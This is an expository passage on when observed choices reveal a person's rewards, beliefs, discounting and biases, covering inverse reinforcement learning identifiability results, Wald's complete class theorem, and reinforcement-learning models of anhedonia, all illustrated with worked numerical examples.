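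Economists usually want to know what would happen if something changed. Rawat and Rust describe a study of car taxes in Denmark, which had varied too little for past data to show the effect of a lower tax, so the researchers estimated car buyers' preferences and used them to simulate new tax rates. The difference between Tom and Priya matters a great deal for such predictions. If the school abolished the tests, Priya would study as often as before, while Tom would study on only 5% of evenings.

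### Assumptions that fix the reward

One way to remove the ambiguity is to assume that reward depends only on the state a person is in, not on their action. This works only for some transition probabilities. Kang explains that choices determine a state-only reward up to an added constant if and only if, for every non-constant potential, the person's action affects the potential's expected next value in at least one state.

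A potential that depends only on the day of the week breaks this condition. Monday follows Sunday whatever a person does, so their choices can't reveal how much they dislike Mondays. In general, choices carry information about a state only if they affect the chance of reaching it.

Even when the condition holds, the assumption can be false. An observer who applied it to Tom would rule out in advance that he dislikes studying. The observer would then infer that passing is worth only 1.25 more to him than failing, since 0.8 × 1.25 = 1, when the real difference is 5.

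Adversarial IRL, which Justin Fu and colleagues introduced in 2017, is designed to learn from the data which part of a person's motivation is reward and which part is potential. Kang argues that even when training succeeds completely, the method recovers only the logarithm of each action's probability, which the observer could have estimated by counting how often the person takes each action. Separating the reward from the potential then requires a reward that depends only on the state, deterministic transitions and enough connections between states.

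Economists more often fix the reward of one action in each state beforehand. In John Rust's model of when to replace a bus engine, that action is replacement, and the cost of a new engine is part of the model's specification. Magnac and Thesmar proved that fixing one reward per state determines all the others. Kang calls this a normalization and not a restriction, because it doesn't limit which preferences the model can represent. That is fair as long as the environment stays the same, but the choice of action can matter once it changes. On test day, Tom's only action is to take the test. An observer who set its reward to 0 whether or not Tom was prepared would conclude that he enjoys studying, and would wrongly expect him to keep studying if there were no tests. The method is much safer when the fixed reward is known, like the price of an engine.

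### Watching the same person in two environments

Suppose the tests become less predictable, so that studying leads to a pass only half the time. For Tom, the long-run value of studying falls to −3 + 0.8 × 0.5 × 5 = −1, and he now studies on 27% of evenings. Priya still studies on 73%. If d is Tom's reward for studying and D his reward for passing, with television and failing still at 0, his behavior in the two environments gives

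d + 0.8 × D = 1

d + 0.4 × D = −1

The only solution is d = −3 and D = 5, so the observer now knows that he dislikes studying and wants to pass.

Cao and colleagues prove in general that observing a softmax agent with the same reward function in two sufficiently different environments, or under two different discount factors, determines the reward up to an added constant. In the earlier count, only 10 numbers were missing, and a second environment would supply 20 more.

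Only some differences between environments help the observer. Moving the test to another room would teach the observer nothing about Tom, because it wouldn't change what studying leads to. According to *Utilizing Prior Solutions for Reward Shaping and Composition in Entropy-Regularized Reinforcement Learning* (2022), the ambiguity remains if the observer can find a non-trivial shaping potential for each environment such that both change the reward function identically. *Identifiability and generalizability from multiple experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) gives a necessary and sufficient condition for two environments and extends the analysis to three.

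Skalse and Abate are more pessimistic about applying what an observer learns in one environment to another, partly because they also let the reward depend on which outcome an action produces. Suppose an action leads to outcome A or outcome B with equal probability. Adding 1,000 to the reward for A and subtracting 1,000 from the reward for B leaves the average unchanged, so an observer can't tell from behavior whether a person's rewards include these amounts. But if the probability of A is 51% in another environment, they make the action worth 20 more there.

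They prove that after any change in the transition probabilities, however small, two reward functions that fit the original behavior can rank policies in almost exactly opposite orders. The same is true after any change in the discount factor, if the person's actions affect what happens next. These are worst cases, and they rely on enormous rewards that happen to cancel out. An observer who has reason to believe a person's rewards are moderate is in a much better position, but that reason can't come from the original behavior.

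### Patience or a stronger desire

The results so far take the discount factor as known. If it isn't, a person who waits for a reward may be patient or may want the reward very much.

Suppose someone can have a reward worth 1 now or a different reward in a month. If the later reward is worth 2 and the monthly discount factor is 0.6, waiting is worth 1.2. If the later reward is worth 3 and the discount factor is 0.4, waiting is also worth 1.2. With β = 1, the person waits 55% of the time in either case. Doubling the delay distinguishes the two cases. Waiting is then worth 2 × 0.6² = 0.72 in the first case, and the person waits 43% of the time. In the second, it is worth 3 × 0.4² = 0.48, and the person waits 37% of the time.

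The randomness of the choices helps here. Someone who always took the better option would wait one month and refuse to wait two under both explanations, so doubling the delay would not distinguish the two explanations. The observer would also have to change the immediate reward, for example to 0.6, which is between 0.48 and 0.72.

The comparison works only if the observer knows β and the value of the immediate reward, and both are the same at each delay. The later reward must be worth as much when it arrives after two months as after one, and the person must be equally confident of getting it. Each month of delay must also reduce its present value by the same factor, which is known as exponential discounting.

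This last assumption is doubtful, because a large body of research suggests that people discount hyperbolically, giving a reward after t months a weight of 1 / (1 + kt). Someone with k = 2 who values the later reward at 3.6 would value waiting for it at 3.6 / 3 = 1.2 after one month and 3.6 / 5 = 0.72 after two. These are the same values as for the exponential discounter who values the reward at 2. A three-month delay would distinguish them, since waiting would be worth 0.51 to the hyperbolic discounter and 0.43 to the exponential one. But if discounting could take any form, no number of delays would be enough, because only the product of the reward's value and its weight affects the choice. The observer would have to offer the later reward immediately, when its weight is 1.

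### Hyperbolic discounting and the gym

A hyperbolic discounter's preferences can change as time passes. *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Agents with Non-Exponential Discounting* (Skalse and Abate, 2025) gives the example of a person deciding whether to join a gym. Joining has a reward of −1, exercising has a reward of −16 one step later, and the benefits have a reward of 30 one step after that. With k = 1, the whole plan is worth −1 − 16/2 + 30/3 = 1 at the start, which is better than going home for 0. But once the person has joined, exercising is worth −16 + 30/2 = −1, so the person now prefers to go home.

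A person can act on such preferences in at least three ways. A resolute person keeps to the original plan, so they join and exercise. A naive person joins, expecting to exercise, and then goes home. A sophisticated person foresees the change of heart and never joins. With exponential discounting, all three would act the same way.

Skalse and Abate prove that choices made under the softmax versions of the naive and sophisticated rules determine the reward up to an adapted form of potential shaping. They also prove that, in nearly every environment, behavior under one way of discounting does not determine what the person would do under another that gives different relative weights to a reward now and a reward one step later.

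Suppose a sophisticated person in the gym example finds exercise only mildly unpleasant, at −1, and doesn't care about its benefits. They assign the same long-run values to joining, exercising and going home as the sophisticated person who values the benefits at 30, so the two behave identically. If both stopped discounting, joining and exercising would be worth −1 − 16 + 30 = 13 to the person who wants to be fit and −1 − 1 + 0 = −2 to the person who doesn't care. So even an observer who knows exactly how someone discounts can't tell, just from seeing them avoid this gym, whether impatience is keeping them from something they want.

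### If the assumed rule is wrong

Everything above assumes that the observer has the right planner. In their 2024 paper, Skalse and Abate also work out what happens when the observer doesn't. Let f be the behavioral model that the observer assumes and g the one that the person really follows. A person with reward function R shows the policy g(R), and the observer infers some reward function R′ for which f(R′) = g(R). Skalse and Abate define f as robust to misspecification with g if four conditions hold:

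- every R′ that the observer could infer is equivalent to R
- f can produce every policy that g can produce
- f leads only to equivalent reward functions when it is correct
- f and g are different

"Equivalent" can mean that two reward functions have the same best policies, or, more strictly, that they rank all policies in the same order. The theorems then state exactly which wrong assumptions are safe:

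| Assumed model | The observer still finds the best policies if the person really follows | The observer still ranks all policies correctly if the person really follows |
|---|---|---|
| Perfect optimization | No other model | No other model |
| Boltzmann rationality | Any model that gives every action some chance and the best actions the highest | Boltzmann rationality with a different β |
| Reward plus a bonus for randomness | No simple description | The same model with a different weight on the bonus |

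Assuming perfect optimization leaves no tolerance for misspecification. The observer learns only which actions are best in each state, so any departure that changes the observed choices also changes the conclusion. Assuming Boltzmann rationality leaves more tolerance because the observer uses exact choice probabilities, which contain more information than is needed to find the best policy. For instance, if a person chose the best of three options 50% of the time, the worst 30% and the middle one 20%, the observer would rank the two inferior options in the wrong order but still identify the best one.

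None of the three models is robust to a wrong discount factor or wrong transition probabilities, by either standard. Suppose an observer of Tom's original behavior assumes that γ is 0.81 instead of 0.8. The inferred rewards then have to satisfy d + 0.81 × D = 1. If the observer infers d = −3.05 and D = 5, the mistake does no harm. But d = −404 and D = 500 fit equally well. Under Tom's real discount factor, these rewards make studying worth −404 + 0.8 × 500 = −4, so an assistant that relied on them would tell him to watch television.

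Skalse and Abate also measure how far an inferred reward function can be from the true one, on a scale where 1 means that the two rank policies in opposite orders. An arbitrarily small mistake in γ or the transition probabilities can produce an error of about 0.5. This is again a worst case, so it doesn't imply that small mistakes usually have this effect. Tom's example shows why an error this large requires large rewards that nearly cancel out.

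Small errors in the observed policy can also matter. If someone chooses apples over cake 50.1% of the time and the observer records 49.9%, the observer will wrongly infer that they prefer cake. Skalse and Abate prove that no model in which choice probabilities vary smoothly with rewards can avoid this problem. However, their proof relies on people who are nearly indifferent about everything, and they suggest it would be natural to exclude the reward functions of such people.

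### Strength of preference

For a single person, a wrong β only changes the scale of the inferred rewards, as in the apple example, so the ranking of policies stays the same.

Comparing people is riskier, as we saw in the example of the apple eater's neighbor, and assuming the wrong β can even reverse the comparison. Suppose there is only one concert ticket. Going to the concert instead of staying home would be worth 2 to Ana, whose β is 0.5, and 1 to Ben, whose β is 2. An observer who assumes that β is 1 for both will conclude from their past choices that Ben would gain twice as much as Ana, when in fact Ana would gain twice as much as Ben. The observer correctly infers that both prefer the concert, but gives the ticket to Ben, who would gain less from it. This example assumes that the strength of two people's desires can be meaningfully compared, which choice data can't establish.

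One person may also choose more carefully in some situations than in others, whereas Skalse and Abate's result allows for a single wrong β across the whole policy. If someone is more careful at work than in the supermarket, an observer who assumes the same β in both places can still find the best policy in the environment where they watched the person, but may badly misjudge how much the person would give up at work for better food.

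### When biases make values easier to infer

Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021), in *Human irrationality*, found that an irrational person is often easier to learn from than a perfectly rational one, if the observer knows how the person is biased. They simulated eight kinds of irrationality, each of which changed one part of the equation for long-run value. Optimistic people, for example, overestimated the probability of good outcomes, and myopic people gave too little weight to the future. Random choice under the softmax rule also counted as an irrationality.

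The simulated people acted in 20 randomly generated environments, each with 10 states, 2 actions and 64 possible reward functions. An observer who knew the exact bias watched up to 30 steps and calculated the probability of each reward function. For seven of the eight irrationalities, at least one level of bias let the observer infer the reward better than perfect rationality did. The exception was a distorted sense of gains and losses. A certain level of optimism worked best. Many other levels of bias, especially extreme ones, made inference worse, so the result shows only that irrationality can help.

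A bias helps an observer infer people's values when it makes people with different values behave differently. In one of the paper's examples, a rational driver merges in the same way whether they prefer a high or a low speed, so an observer can't learn which they prefer. A myopic driver who likes speed starts to overtake on the right, while a myopic driver who prefers to go slowly stays in the lane. Similarly, in the choice between a reward now and a reward later, doubling the delay revealed something about the softmax chooser but nothing about the perfectly rational one. Chan and colleagues prove that softmax choice can be arbitrarily more informative than perfect rationality.

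These benefits depend on the observer using the right model. An observer who treated a systematically biased person as rational apart from random noise sometimes drew worse conclusions than one who ignored the behavior and kept the initial probabilities. An observer who knew the type of bias but not its exact strength still did better than one who assumed random noise.

That last finding is more encouraging than Skalse and Abate's theorems, in which a tiny error in the discount factor can ruin the inference. The two are compatible because the theorems cover every possible reward function, including those with huge rewards that cancel out, whereas Chan and colleagues measured average performance over a limited set. Their results are a better guide to typical cases if real people's values resemble the ones they simulated.

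Chan and colleagues used simulated people because testing the method on real people is circular. Researchers need to know someone's values to check whether an observer has inferred them correctly. They could ask the person or study more of their behavior, but interpreting the answers or the behavior would already require the right model of the person's biases.

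## False beliefs or unusual preferences

Nora thinks a thief visits her street on 10% of days, and her bicycle is worth 10 to her. Leo thinks a thief visits his street on 50% of days, but his bicycle is worth only 2 to him. If the thief takes any unguarded bicycle, each has an expected loss of 1 a day from parking in the street, so each would pay up to 1 a day for guarded parking. An observer who varied the price of guarded parking could learn the product of the believed risk and the bicycle's value, but not the two factors separately.

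The theorems in the previous section avoid this problem by assuming that the person has correct beliefs about what each action leads to. If beliefs can be wrong, anyone who wants to help needs to know whether a choice comes from a false belief or an unusual preference. Suppose the true rate in both streets is 10%. Telling Leo this would save him money, because guarding his bicycle is worth only 0.2 a day, but telling Nora would change nothing.

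An observer can use new evidence to tell Nora and Leo apart if the price also varies. Suppose an app gives a warning on 80% of the days when a thief comes and on 20% of the days when none does. By Bayes' rule, a warning raises Nora's estimate of the risk from 10% to 31% and Leo's from 50% to 80%. Nora would now pay up to 3.1 and Leo only up to 1.6. But if the price stayed at 1, the observer couldn't tell them apart, however reliable the app was. Both start out undecided at that price, so any sign of danger would make both pay and any sign of safety would make both refuse. The test also requires both to know how reliable the app is and to update their beliefs correctly. If Leo reacted too strongly to warnings, an observer could mistake him for someone with a more valuable bicycle.

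### The complete class theorem

Some behavior makes no sense under any belief about thieves. The complete class theorem, which grew out of the work of the statistician Abraham Wald, including *Statistical Decision Functions* (Wald, 1949), describes which behavior does. It concerns decision rules, which assign an action to each thing a person might observe. Nora has four simple rules to choose from:

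| Rule | Expected loss on a day with a thief | Expected loss on a day without one |
|---|---|---|
| Always pay | 1 | 1 |
| Pay only after a warning | 2.8 | 0.2 |
| Never pay | 10 | 0 |
| Pay only when there is no warning | 8.2 | 0.8 |

One rule dominates another if it does at least as well in every state of the world and better in at least one. A rule is admissible if no other rule dominates it, including rules that involve tossing a coin. Paying only when there is no warning is inadmissible because paying only after a warning dominates it. The other three rules in the table are admissible.

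A rule is Bayes if it has the lowest average loss under some prior, an assignment of probabilities to the states before any evidence comes in. Chaganty (1986), in *On The Elementary Theorems of Decision Theory*, states that when the number of possible states is finite, every admissible rule is Bayes for some prior. In the full theorem, each rule that isn't Bayes is also dominated by some Bayes rule. This part needs further conditions, which roughly ensure that the best achievable rules exist and that a rule can't be improved on forever.

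In the proof, each rule is a point whose coordinates are its expected losses in the two states. Because a person can choose between rules at random, the points fill a convex region. An admissible rule lies on the lower-left edge, where a straight line can touch the region without cutting through it. The line's slope gives the relative weights of the two states, and these weights are the prior.

For Nora, paying only after a warning is the best rule if she thinks the chance of a thief is between 2.7% and 31%. For someone who would lose only 2, it is the best rule if they think the chance is between 20% and 80%. The same habit therefore fits many combinations of belief and loss.

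The theorem can fail when there are infinitely many states. According to Duanmu and Roy (2016), in *On Extended Admissible Procedures and their Nonstandard Bayes Risk*, it fails even in finite-dimensional spaces, for example when the unknown quantity can be any real number. Under strong regularity conditions, admissible rules are still limits of Bayes rules. Under stricter conditions, they are best for an "improper" prior, which isn't a real probability distribution because its total probability is infinite.

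### Disordered behavior as optimal behavior

Computational psychiatrists use the theorem to describe patients as people who reason well from unusual beliefs. In *Observing the Observer (I)*, Daunizeau, den Ouden and colleagues (2010) apply it to experimenters who want to infer both a person's beliefs and their losses. They conclude that more than one pair of beliefs and losses always explains an admissible decision rule. To address this, they propose that the experimenter state in advance which beliefs and losses are plausible. This produces a single best estimate, but the estimate then depends partly on the experimenter's assumptions. For example, an experimenter who assumed that most people put the risk of theft near 10% would conclude that Leo owns an expensive bicycle.

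Schwartenbeck, FitzGerald and colleagues (2015), in *Optimal inference with suboptimal models*, apply the idea to addiction. In their task, a player gets an offer of between 9 and 35 pence and can accept it or wait for an offer of 80 pence. The longer the player waits, the less likely the high offer becomes and the more likely the game is to withdraw the low one. They simulated players with different prior beliefs:

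- Players with little confidence that their plans would succeed accepted early and at less consistent times.
- Players who overestimated the risk of withdrawal also accepted early.
- Players who underestimated that risk held out too long, as a pathological gambler might.

Schwartenbeck and colleagues suggest that lack of confidence could explain impulsive choices in addiction, while pessimism about an offer being withdrawn could explain similar choices in obsessive-compulsive disorder. If they are right, two patients who both accept too early may need different treatment. The approach is useful mainly because it replaces the label "suboptimal" with specific hypotheses that make different predictions. But the paper only simulates addictive behavior and leaves tests on patients to later work.

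It is also debatable whether all of these parameters are beliefs. Schwartenbeck and colleagues note that their confidence parameter is formally similar to the inverse temperature β, which other researchers use to measure how noisily people choose, but players in their model revise their confidence as the game goes on. Someone might also accept early because they care little about the extra money, and the model has a separate parameter for that.

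Others have stated the theorem too broadly. *The Active Inference Model of Coherence Therapy* (2023) says for any behavior there is a prior belief that makes it optimal, and *Computational psychiatry* (2022) says this holds whatever the reward function. Nora's table contains a counterexample, because given her losses and a correct understanding of the app, no belief about thieves justifies paying only when there is no warning. The habit does make sense if she thinks a warning means the street is safe, but then her unusual belief is about the app. If the losses can also vary freely, Wald's theorem is unnecessary, because Armstrong and Mindermann's greedy explanation already makes any behavior optimal.

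So finding a prior that makes a patient's behavior optimal is no evidence that the patient reasons well. *Bayesian inferences about the self (and others)*, a 2014 review, makes this point under the heading "The embarrassment of Bayesian riches". It gives drug-induced psychosis and dementia as likely examples of inference itself breaking down, even though some priors and utilities would fit the behavior. *Computational psychiatry* acknowledges that the theorem might seem to justify "just so" stories, but argues that it also lets clinicians characterize any patient by their prior beliefs. This may be a convenient way to summarize patients, but it doesn't show that their beliefs are what went wrong.

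It also doesn't separate beliefs from values. Many of these psychiatrists work with active inference, a theory in which people act so as to make their expectations come true. *What is value* (2012) explains that such a model can replace a cost function with prior beliefs and produce the same behavior. The model then describes someone who wants a drink as someone who expects to have one. Accurate crime figures might correct Leo's belief about thieves, but no figures would correct an "expectation" that is really a desire.

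### The donut store

To distinguish beliefs from values, an observer can model both and infer them together. *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2016) does this for people who may have false beliefs and may also discount the future hyperbolically.

In their example, Alice sets out along the shortest path to a vegetarian cafe, passes a donut store and goes in. She could have gone to a branch of the same store closer to where she started if she had wanted a donut all along, or kept walking if she had wanted the cafe. Beth starts from the same place and takes a longer route to the cafe that avoids the donut store.

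Each place to eat has one utility on arrival and another a step later, which is how the model represents temptation. Suppose a donut is worth 10 on arrival and −8 afterwards, while the cafe is worth nothing on arrival and 10 afterwards. An outcome d steps away has a weight of 1/(1 + d). The near donut store is 3 steps away, the one on the way to the cafe is 4, and the cafe is 6 by the short route and 8 by the long one. From the start, the options are worth:

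| Plan | Value at the start |
|---|---|
| Cafe by the short route | 10/8 = 1.25 |
| Cafe by the long route | 10/10 = 1 |
| Near donut store | 10/4 − 8/5 = 0.9 |
| Donut store on the way | 10/5 − 8/6 = 0.67 |

Alice and Beth both value the cafe at 10 and a donut at 2 before discounting. Alice is naive, like the person who joined the gym expecting to exercise, so she takes the short route. At the door of the donut store, a donut is worth 10 − 8/2 = 6 to her and the cafe, two steps farther on, is worth only 10/4 = 2.5, so she goes in. Beth is sophisticated and foresees that the short route would lead her to a donut, which is worth only 0.67 to her when she chooses her route, so she takes the long one.

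The model's two types of agent differ only in how they predict their own future choices. Both have beliefs about which places are open, update them by Bayes' rule when they see something new, and choose by the softmax rule.

False beliefs or unusual preferences could also explain these choices. Alice may have gone to the farther donut store because she didn't know the near one was open, or because she prefers the farther branch. If the noodle shop on Beth's route was closed, she may have been heading there for lunch and settled for the cafe when she found out.

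To weigh these explanations, Evans and colleagues describe an agent by its utilities, beliefs, discount rate, noise level and type (naive, sophisticated or not discounting). They divide the range of each continuous quantity into a grid and give every combination of values the same initial probability. They then update each combination's probability based on how likely it was to produce the observed path.

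The results show that the preferences inferred from a path depend on the biases and beliefs assumed. If Alice is naive, she must value the cafe more than the donut store, since she set out for it, but not by enough to resist the donut. Beth's route suggests that she likes noodles if she thought the noodle shop was open, but gives no evidence either way if she thought it was closed.

Evans and colleagues also gave the model three trips by the same person, who chose donuts twice and took Beth's long route to the cafe once. A model that doesn't allow for time inconsistency infers that the person prefers donuts and attributes the cafe trip to noise. Their model gives a 59% probability that the person prefers the cafe, and a higher probability if its prior makes large amounts of noise less likely.

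Three experiments compared the model's inferences with those of human judges. In the first, 120 people knew that the walker had accurate information and had already seen two trips that suggested a liking for the cafe. They rated giving in to temptation as the best explanation of Alice's path, and avoiding temptation as the best explanation of Beth's. In the second, 71 people wrote their own explanations without this background, and cited false beliefs and plain preferences more often than temptation. The model's three most plausible explanations for each path matched theirs.

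In the third experiment, 50 people saw the three trips, and 54% inferred a preference for the cafe. Evans and colleagues call this a majority and report a 95% margin of error of 7 percentage points, but the usual margin for 50 people giving one answer each would be about 14 points. Both margins include 50%, so people may well be evenly split. The result shows more clearly that many people didn't infer a preference for donuts just because the person had chosen them more often.

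Agreement with human judges shows that the model's interpretations of behavior are somewhat like people's. It can't show that either interpretation is correct, because nobody in the experiments had real preferences to check against. Evans and colleagues list finding a better standard than human judgment as a priority for later research.

### What easy decisions hide

The noodle shop example suggests that a person's beliefs can determine how much their choices reveal. *Uncertain Decisions Facilitate Better Preference Learning* (Laidlaw and Russell, 2021) proves a general result of this kind for yes-or-no decisions: uncertainty makes a person's values easier to infer, contrary to the usual intuition.

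Laidlaw and Russell consider an emergency room doctor who has to decide whether to treat a patient for a heart attack. The doctor can err by treating a healthy patient or by failing to treat a sick one, and Laidlaw and Russell show that only the relative severity of these mistakes affects the decision. They write c for the severity of the first mistake and 1 − c for the severity of the second. The best rule is to treat whenever the probability of a heart attack is at least c. A doctor who starts treating at 10% considers a missed heart attack nine times as bad as an unnecessary treatment.

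If every test result were conclusive, the probability would always be 0 or 1. Doctors with a c of 0.1 and 0.9 would then make the same decisions, so no number of decisions would distinguish them. Decisions about borderline patients reveal c, because they show the probability at which the doctor switches from waiting to treating.

For a desired precision ε and a permitted failure rate δ, Laidlaw and Russell prove that

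ln(2/δ) / (ε × density of cases near c)

decisions are enough. If patients' probabilities are evenly distributed between 0 and 1, the density is 1, and 74 decisions locate c to within 0.05 with 95% confidence. If borderline patients are a tenth as common, it takes 738. Laidlaw and Russell also prove that no method can do better by more than a constant factor.

The result extends to some doctors who decide badly. Suppose a doctor looks only at blood pressure and heart rate. An observer who knows this can calculate the probability of a heart attack from those two measurements alone and find the doctor's threshold as before. An observer who doesn't know what the doctor ignores can still find the threshold under an additional smoothness condition, but the number of decisions needed grows with 1/ε² instead of 1/ε. If the observer knows only that the doctor's decisions are close to optimal, they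 can't identify c even with unlimited data.

All of this assumes that the doctor and the observer both know the true probabilities. Without that assumption, the bicycle problem returns. A doctor who treats patients whose real risk is 10% may consider missed heart attacks nine times as bad as unnecessary treatments, or may consider the two mistakes equally bad but believe that these patients have a 50% risk. Laidlaw and Russell suggest using their method to check whether doctors apply different values of c to patients with and without insurance. A difference could reveal unfair priorities, but it could also come from a mistaken belief about how often each group has heart attacks.

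### Varying the noise

Research on perception comes closer to inferring beliefs and losses together. In a typical experiment, a person briefly sees a tilted bar and then reproduces its angle. Bayesian models explain the person's errors using a prior about which angles are common, how precisely the senses register each angle, and a loss function for errors. Acerbi, Ma and Vijayakumar (2014) warned in *A Framework for Testing Identifiability of Bayesian Models of Perception* that different combinations of these can be impossible to tell apart from the data.

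Hahn, Wang and Wei (2026), in *Identifiability of Bayesian models of perception*, work out when the components can be separated. They assume that the loss is the size of the error raised to some power p. With p = 2, for instance, an error twice as large is four times as bad. If the sensory noise is small and equally strong on every trial, the responses reveal the sensory precision, but they leave the prior and p confounded. Changing the power from p₁ to p₂ makes no difference to the predicted responses if one also multiplies the prior at each angle by

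J^((p₂ − p₁)/4)

where J is the Fisher information about that angle. Suppose J is four times as high for vertical bars as for diagonal ones. A person with p = 2 who thinks all angles equally common will then respond like a person with p = 6 who thinks vertical bars four times as common as diagonal ones.

Hahn and colleagues prove that two different low noise levels are usually enough to recover all three components, even if the experimenter doesn't know how strong the noise is. This works because different combinations of prior and loss predict different changes in people's average errors as the noise increases. Experimenters can vary the noise by showing the bar for longer or shorter times.

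They tested this on published data from people who saw patterns for between 20 milliseconds and 1 second. With 2,000 trials at a single duration, the best and worst values of p generally differed by less than 5 units of log-likelihood, a measure of fit. When the 2,000 trials were split between two very different durations, the difference could exceed 20. In simulations, using four noise levels instead of one could help more than doubling the number of trials.

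Varying the noise can't distinguish Nora from Leo at a fixed price of 1, however reliable the warning. Hahn and colleagues' method succeeds because they restrict the loss function to a single family, use the same exponent for every angle and observe a range of responses instead of a yes or no. They also assume that people combine evidence with their priors as Bayes' rule requires, and their theorems apply only when the noise is small. The loss they recover describes how bad a large error is compared with a small one, which is much narrower than a full account of what someone wants.

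Even within these limits, Hahn and colleagues' method can't identify some models. They prove that these models have a total volume of zero in the space of possible models, so one picked at random would almost never be among them. But researchers often use one of them for judgments of time and magnitude. It combines a lognormal prior with Weber's law, by which the smallest difference people can notice grows in proportion to the size of what they are judging. When Hahn and colleagues fitted this model to data from people reproducing time intervals, every loss function they tried fit about equally well, and in simulations adding more noise levels didn't help. To fix this, they propose changing people's expectations by first exposing them to a different mix of intervals. This worked in simulation, but they haven't yet tried it on people.

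## Weak reward, noisy choice or slow learning

Anhedonia, a core symptom of depression, is a loss of pleasure or interest in things most people find rewarding. Clinicians usually measure it with questionnaires about how much a person enjoys food, hobbies or company. Suppose someone with anhedonia plays the two slot machines described earlier and picks the better one less often than other players. The payouts may be worth less to them, which would be a difference in what they value. Or they may value the payouts as much as anyone but choose more noisily, or learn more slowly which machine is better.

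Psychiatrists want to know which explanation is right, since each suggests a different cause and perhaps a different treatment. Unlike most observers of human behavior, they control the rewards and the odds in their experiments. But with the standard learning model, they can't separate weak valuation from noisy choice at all, and they need a lot of data to separate weak valuation from slow learning.

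### Sensitivity and noise

To represent how much a reward is worth to a person, researchers add a reward sensitivity parameter, ρ, to the learning model:

new V = old V + α × (ρ × reward − old V)

If the estimates start at zero, doubling ρ doubles every estimate that follows. The softmax rule multiplies the estimates by β, so the choices depend only on the product of ρ and β. A player with a ρ of 3 and a β of 1 would behave exactly like the earlier slot-machine player, who had a ρ of 1 and a β of 3. As with the apple eater, observing more choices wouldn't help tell the two players apart. A researcher could separate ρ from β by fixing the starting estimate at a nonzero number, but the result would depend on that number.

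Researchers fix either ρ or β by convention. *Mapping anhedonia onto reinforcement learning* (Huys, Pizzagalli and colleagues, 2013) keeps ρ and leaves out β, which amounts to setting it to 1. The paper notes that β could replace ρ exactly, so indifference to reward could be mistaken for too much exploration. Other teams assume each reward is worth the same to everyone and estimate β, or its inverse, the temperature. A low product of ρ and β then appears as noisy choice. *Learning and Choice in Mood Disorders* (Robinson and Chase, 2017) calls value and temperature "two sides of the same coin". It describes the main result of Huys and colleagues as a rise in temperature, although the original paper reports a fall in reward sensitivity.

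You can't tell from the names which convention a paper uses. Harlé, Stein and colleagues (2026), in *Neurocomputational training to boost reward learning and sensitivity in anhedonic individuals*, estimate an inverse temperature and call it reward maximization or reward sensitivity. They gave 50 people with anhedonia a single session of slot-machine games. The machines' odds varied widely for half of the people and were similar for the rest. The parameter rose by an average of 1.13 in the first group and 0.23 in the second. The training may have made points more attractive, but it seems at least as likely that an hour of hunting for the best machine taught people to stick with it once they found it. In a table of earlier findings, Robinson and Chase use "reduced reward sensitivity" to mean a third thing, a lower learning rate for rewards. They list seven studies that found it and four that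 didn't.

Letting people refuse offers can help distinguish weak reward from noisy choice. Robinson and Chase note that most experiments force a choice between two options, so someone who cares about neither still has to press a key, and the result looks random. *Impaired reward sensitivity in Parkinson's depression is unresponsive to dopamine treatment* (2025) instead let participants accept or decline offers of reward for effort. The model had one weight for reward, one for effort and one for a general tendency to accept. Noisier choice would shrink all three, because β multiplies each of them. People with both Parkinson's disease and depression gave reward markedly less weight than healthy people did, while the groups didn't differ significantly on the other two weights. This looks more like weak valuation than noise, although a real difference in the other weights could have been too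 small to detect. Even with this design, we can infer only how much reward matters relative to effort.

### Sensitivity and learning speed

Reward sensitivity and the learning rate are easier to separate, at least in principle. Suppose two people start from an estimate of zero and have a β of 1. The first has a sensitivity of 4 and a learning rate of 0.1, and the second has a sensitivity of 2 and a learning rate of 0.2. One reward moves both estimates to 0.4, since the first step is just the product of the two parameters. As the rewards continue, the estimates diverge. The percentages show how often each person would choose this option over one with an estimate of zero:

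| Rewards in a row | Sensitivity 4, learning rate 0.1 | Sensitivity 2, learning rate 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.4 (60%) | 0.4 (60%) |
| 5 | 1.64 (84%) | 1.34 (79%) |
| 20 | 3.51 (97%) | 1.98 (88%) |

The learning rate determines how quickly the estimate rises, and the sensitivity determines where it levels off. An observer who stops after a few rewards can infer little more than the product of the two. Telling an 84% choice rate from a 79% one with reasonable confidence takes around 300 choices, and a learner passes through this early stage only once for each option. After 20 rewards, a few dozen choices would be enough.

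When payouts depend on chance, the estimates never fully settle, so an observer can also learn about the two parameters from how strongly choices depend on older rewards. The influence of a reward fades by 10% with each later play for the first person and by 20% for the second. After five plays, a reward that originally added 0.4 contributes 0.24 to the first person's estimate and 0.13 to the second's. These differences are small compared with the noise in most people's choices, so detecting them also takes many trials.

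### Long and short mouths

Huys and colleagues tried to get enough data by pooling six datasets, with 392 sessions from 313 people who had all done versions of the same task. A cartoon face appeared on a screen, a mouth flashed up for a tenth of a second, and the participant reported whether it was long or short. In the standard version the mouths measured 13 and 11.5 millimeters, so people were often unsure. Correct answers earned money 75% of the time for one mouth and only 30% for the other. Nobody told the participants this, but anyone who was unsure did better to guess the mouth that paid more often.

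Over the 300 trials, people usually develop a bias toward the better-paid answer, and people with anhedonia develop a weaker one. Either low sensitivity to reward or a low learning rate could produce this weaker bias. To find out which did, Huys and colleagues fitted models in which each choice depended on the instructions, which favored the correct answer, and on the reward the person had come to expect.

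They compared four versions of the model. In the first, people learned a separate value for each combination of mouth and key. In the second, they learned only which key was rewarded. The third mixed the two, weighted by how sure the person was about which mouth had appeared, and the fourth added the possibility that people experienced a missing reward as a punishment. The third version gave the best balance of fit and simplicity. Its average weight was 0.53, where 0.5 would mean ignoring the mouth, so people mostly learned which key was rewarded.

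Among the 255 people with complete questionnaires, those with more anhedonia had lower reward sensitivity (p = 0.005 after correction for multiple tests). Anhedonia had no significant link with the learning rate. Huys and colleagues then tested whether sensitivity or learning rate better explained the differences between groups. The evidence favored sensitivity by a factor of more than 20, both when they compared currently depressed people with healthy ones and when they compared the most and least anhedonic fifths of all participants.

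The drug pramipexole did the opposite, lowering the learning rate more than the sensitivity. Pramipexole stimulates dopamine receptors, but researchers believe that the low dose in this study reduced the brief bursts of dopamine that follow unexpected rewards. Many neuroscientists think that these bursts carry the prediction error. Shrinking the whole prediction error is mathematically the same as lowering the learning rate, so the result fits the theory, though it comes from one study of 24 people. Stress, which the experimenters induced by threatening participants with electric shocks, did not clearly affect one parameter more than the other.

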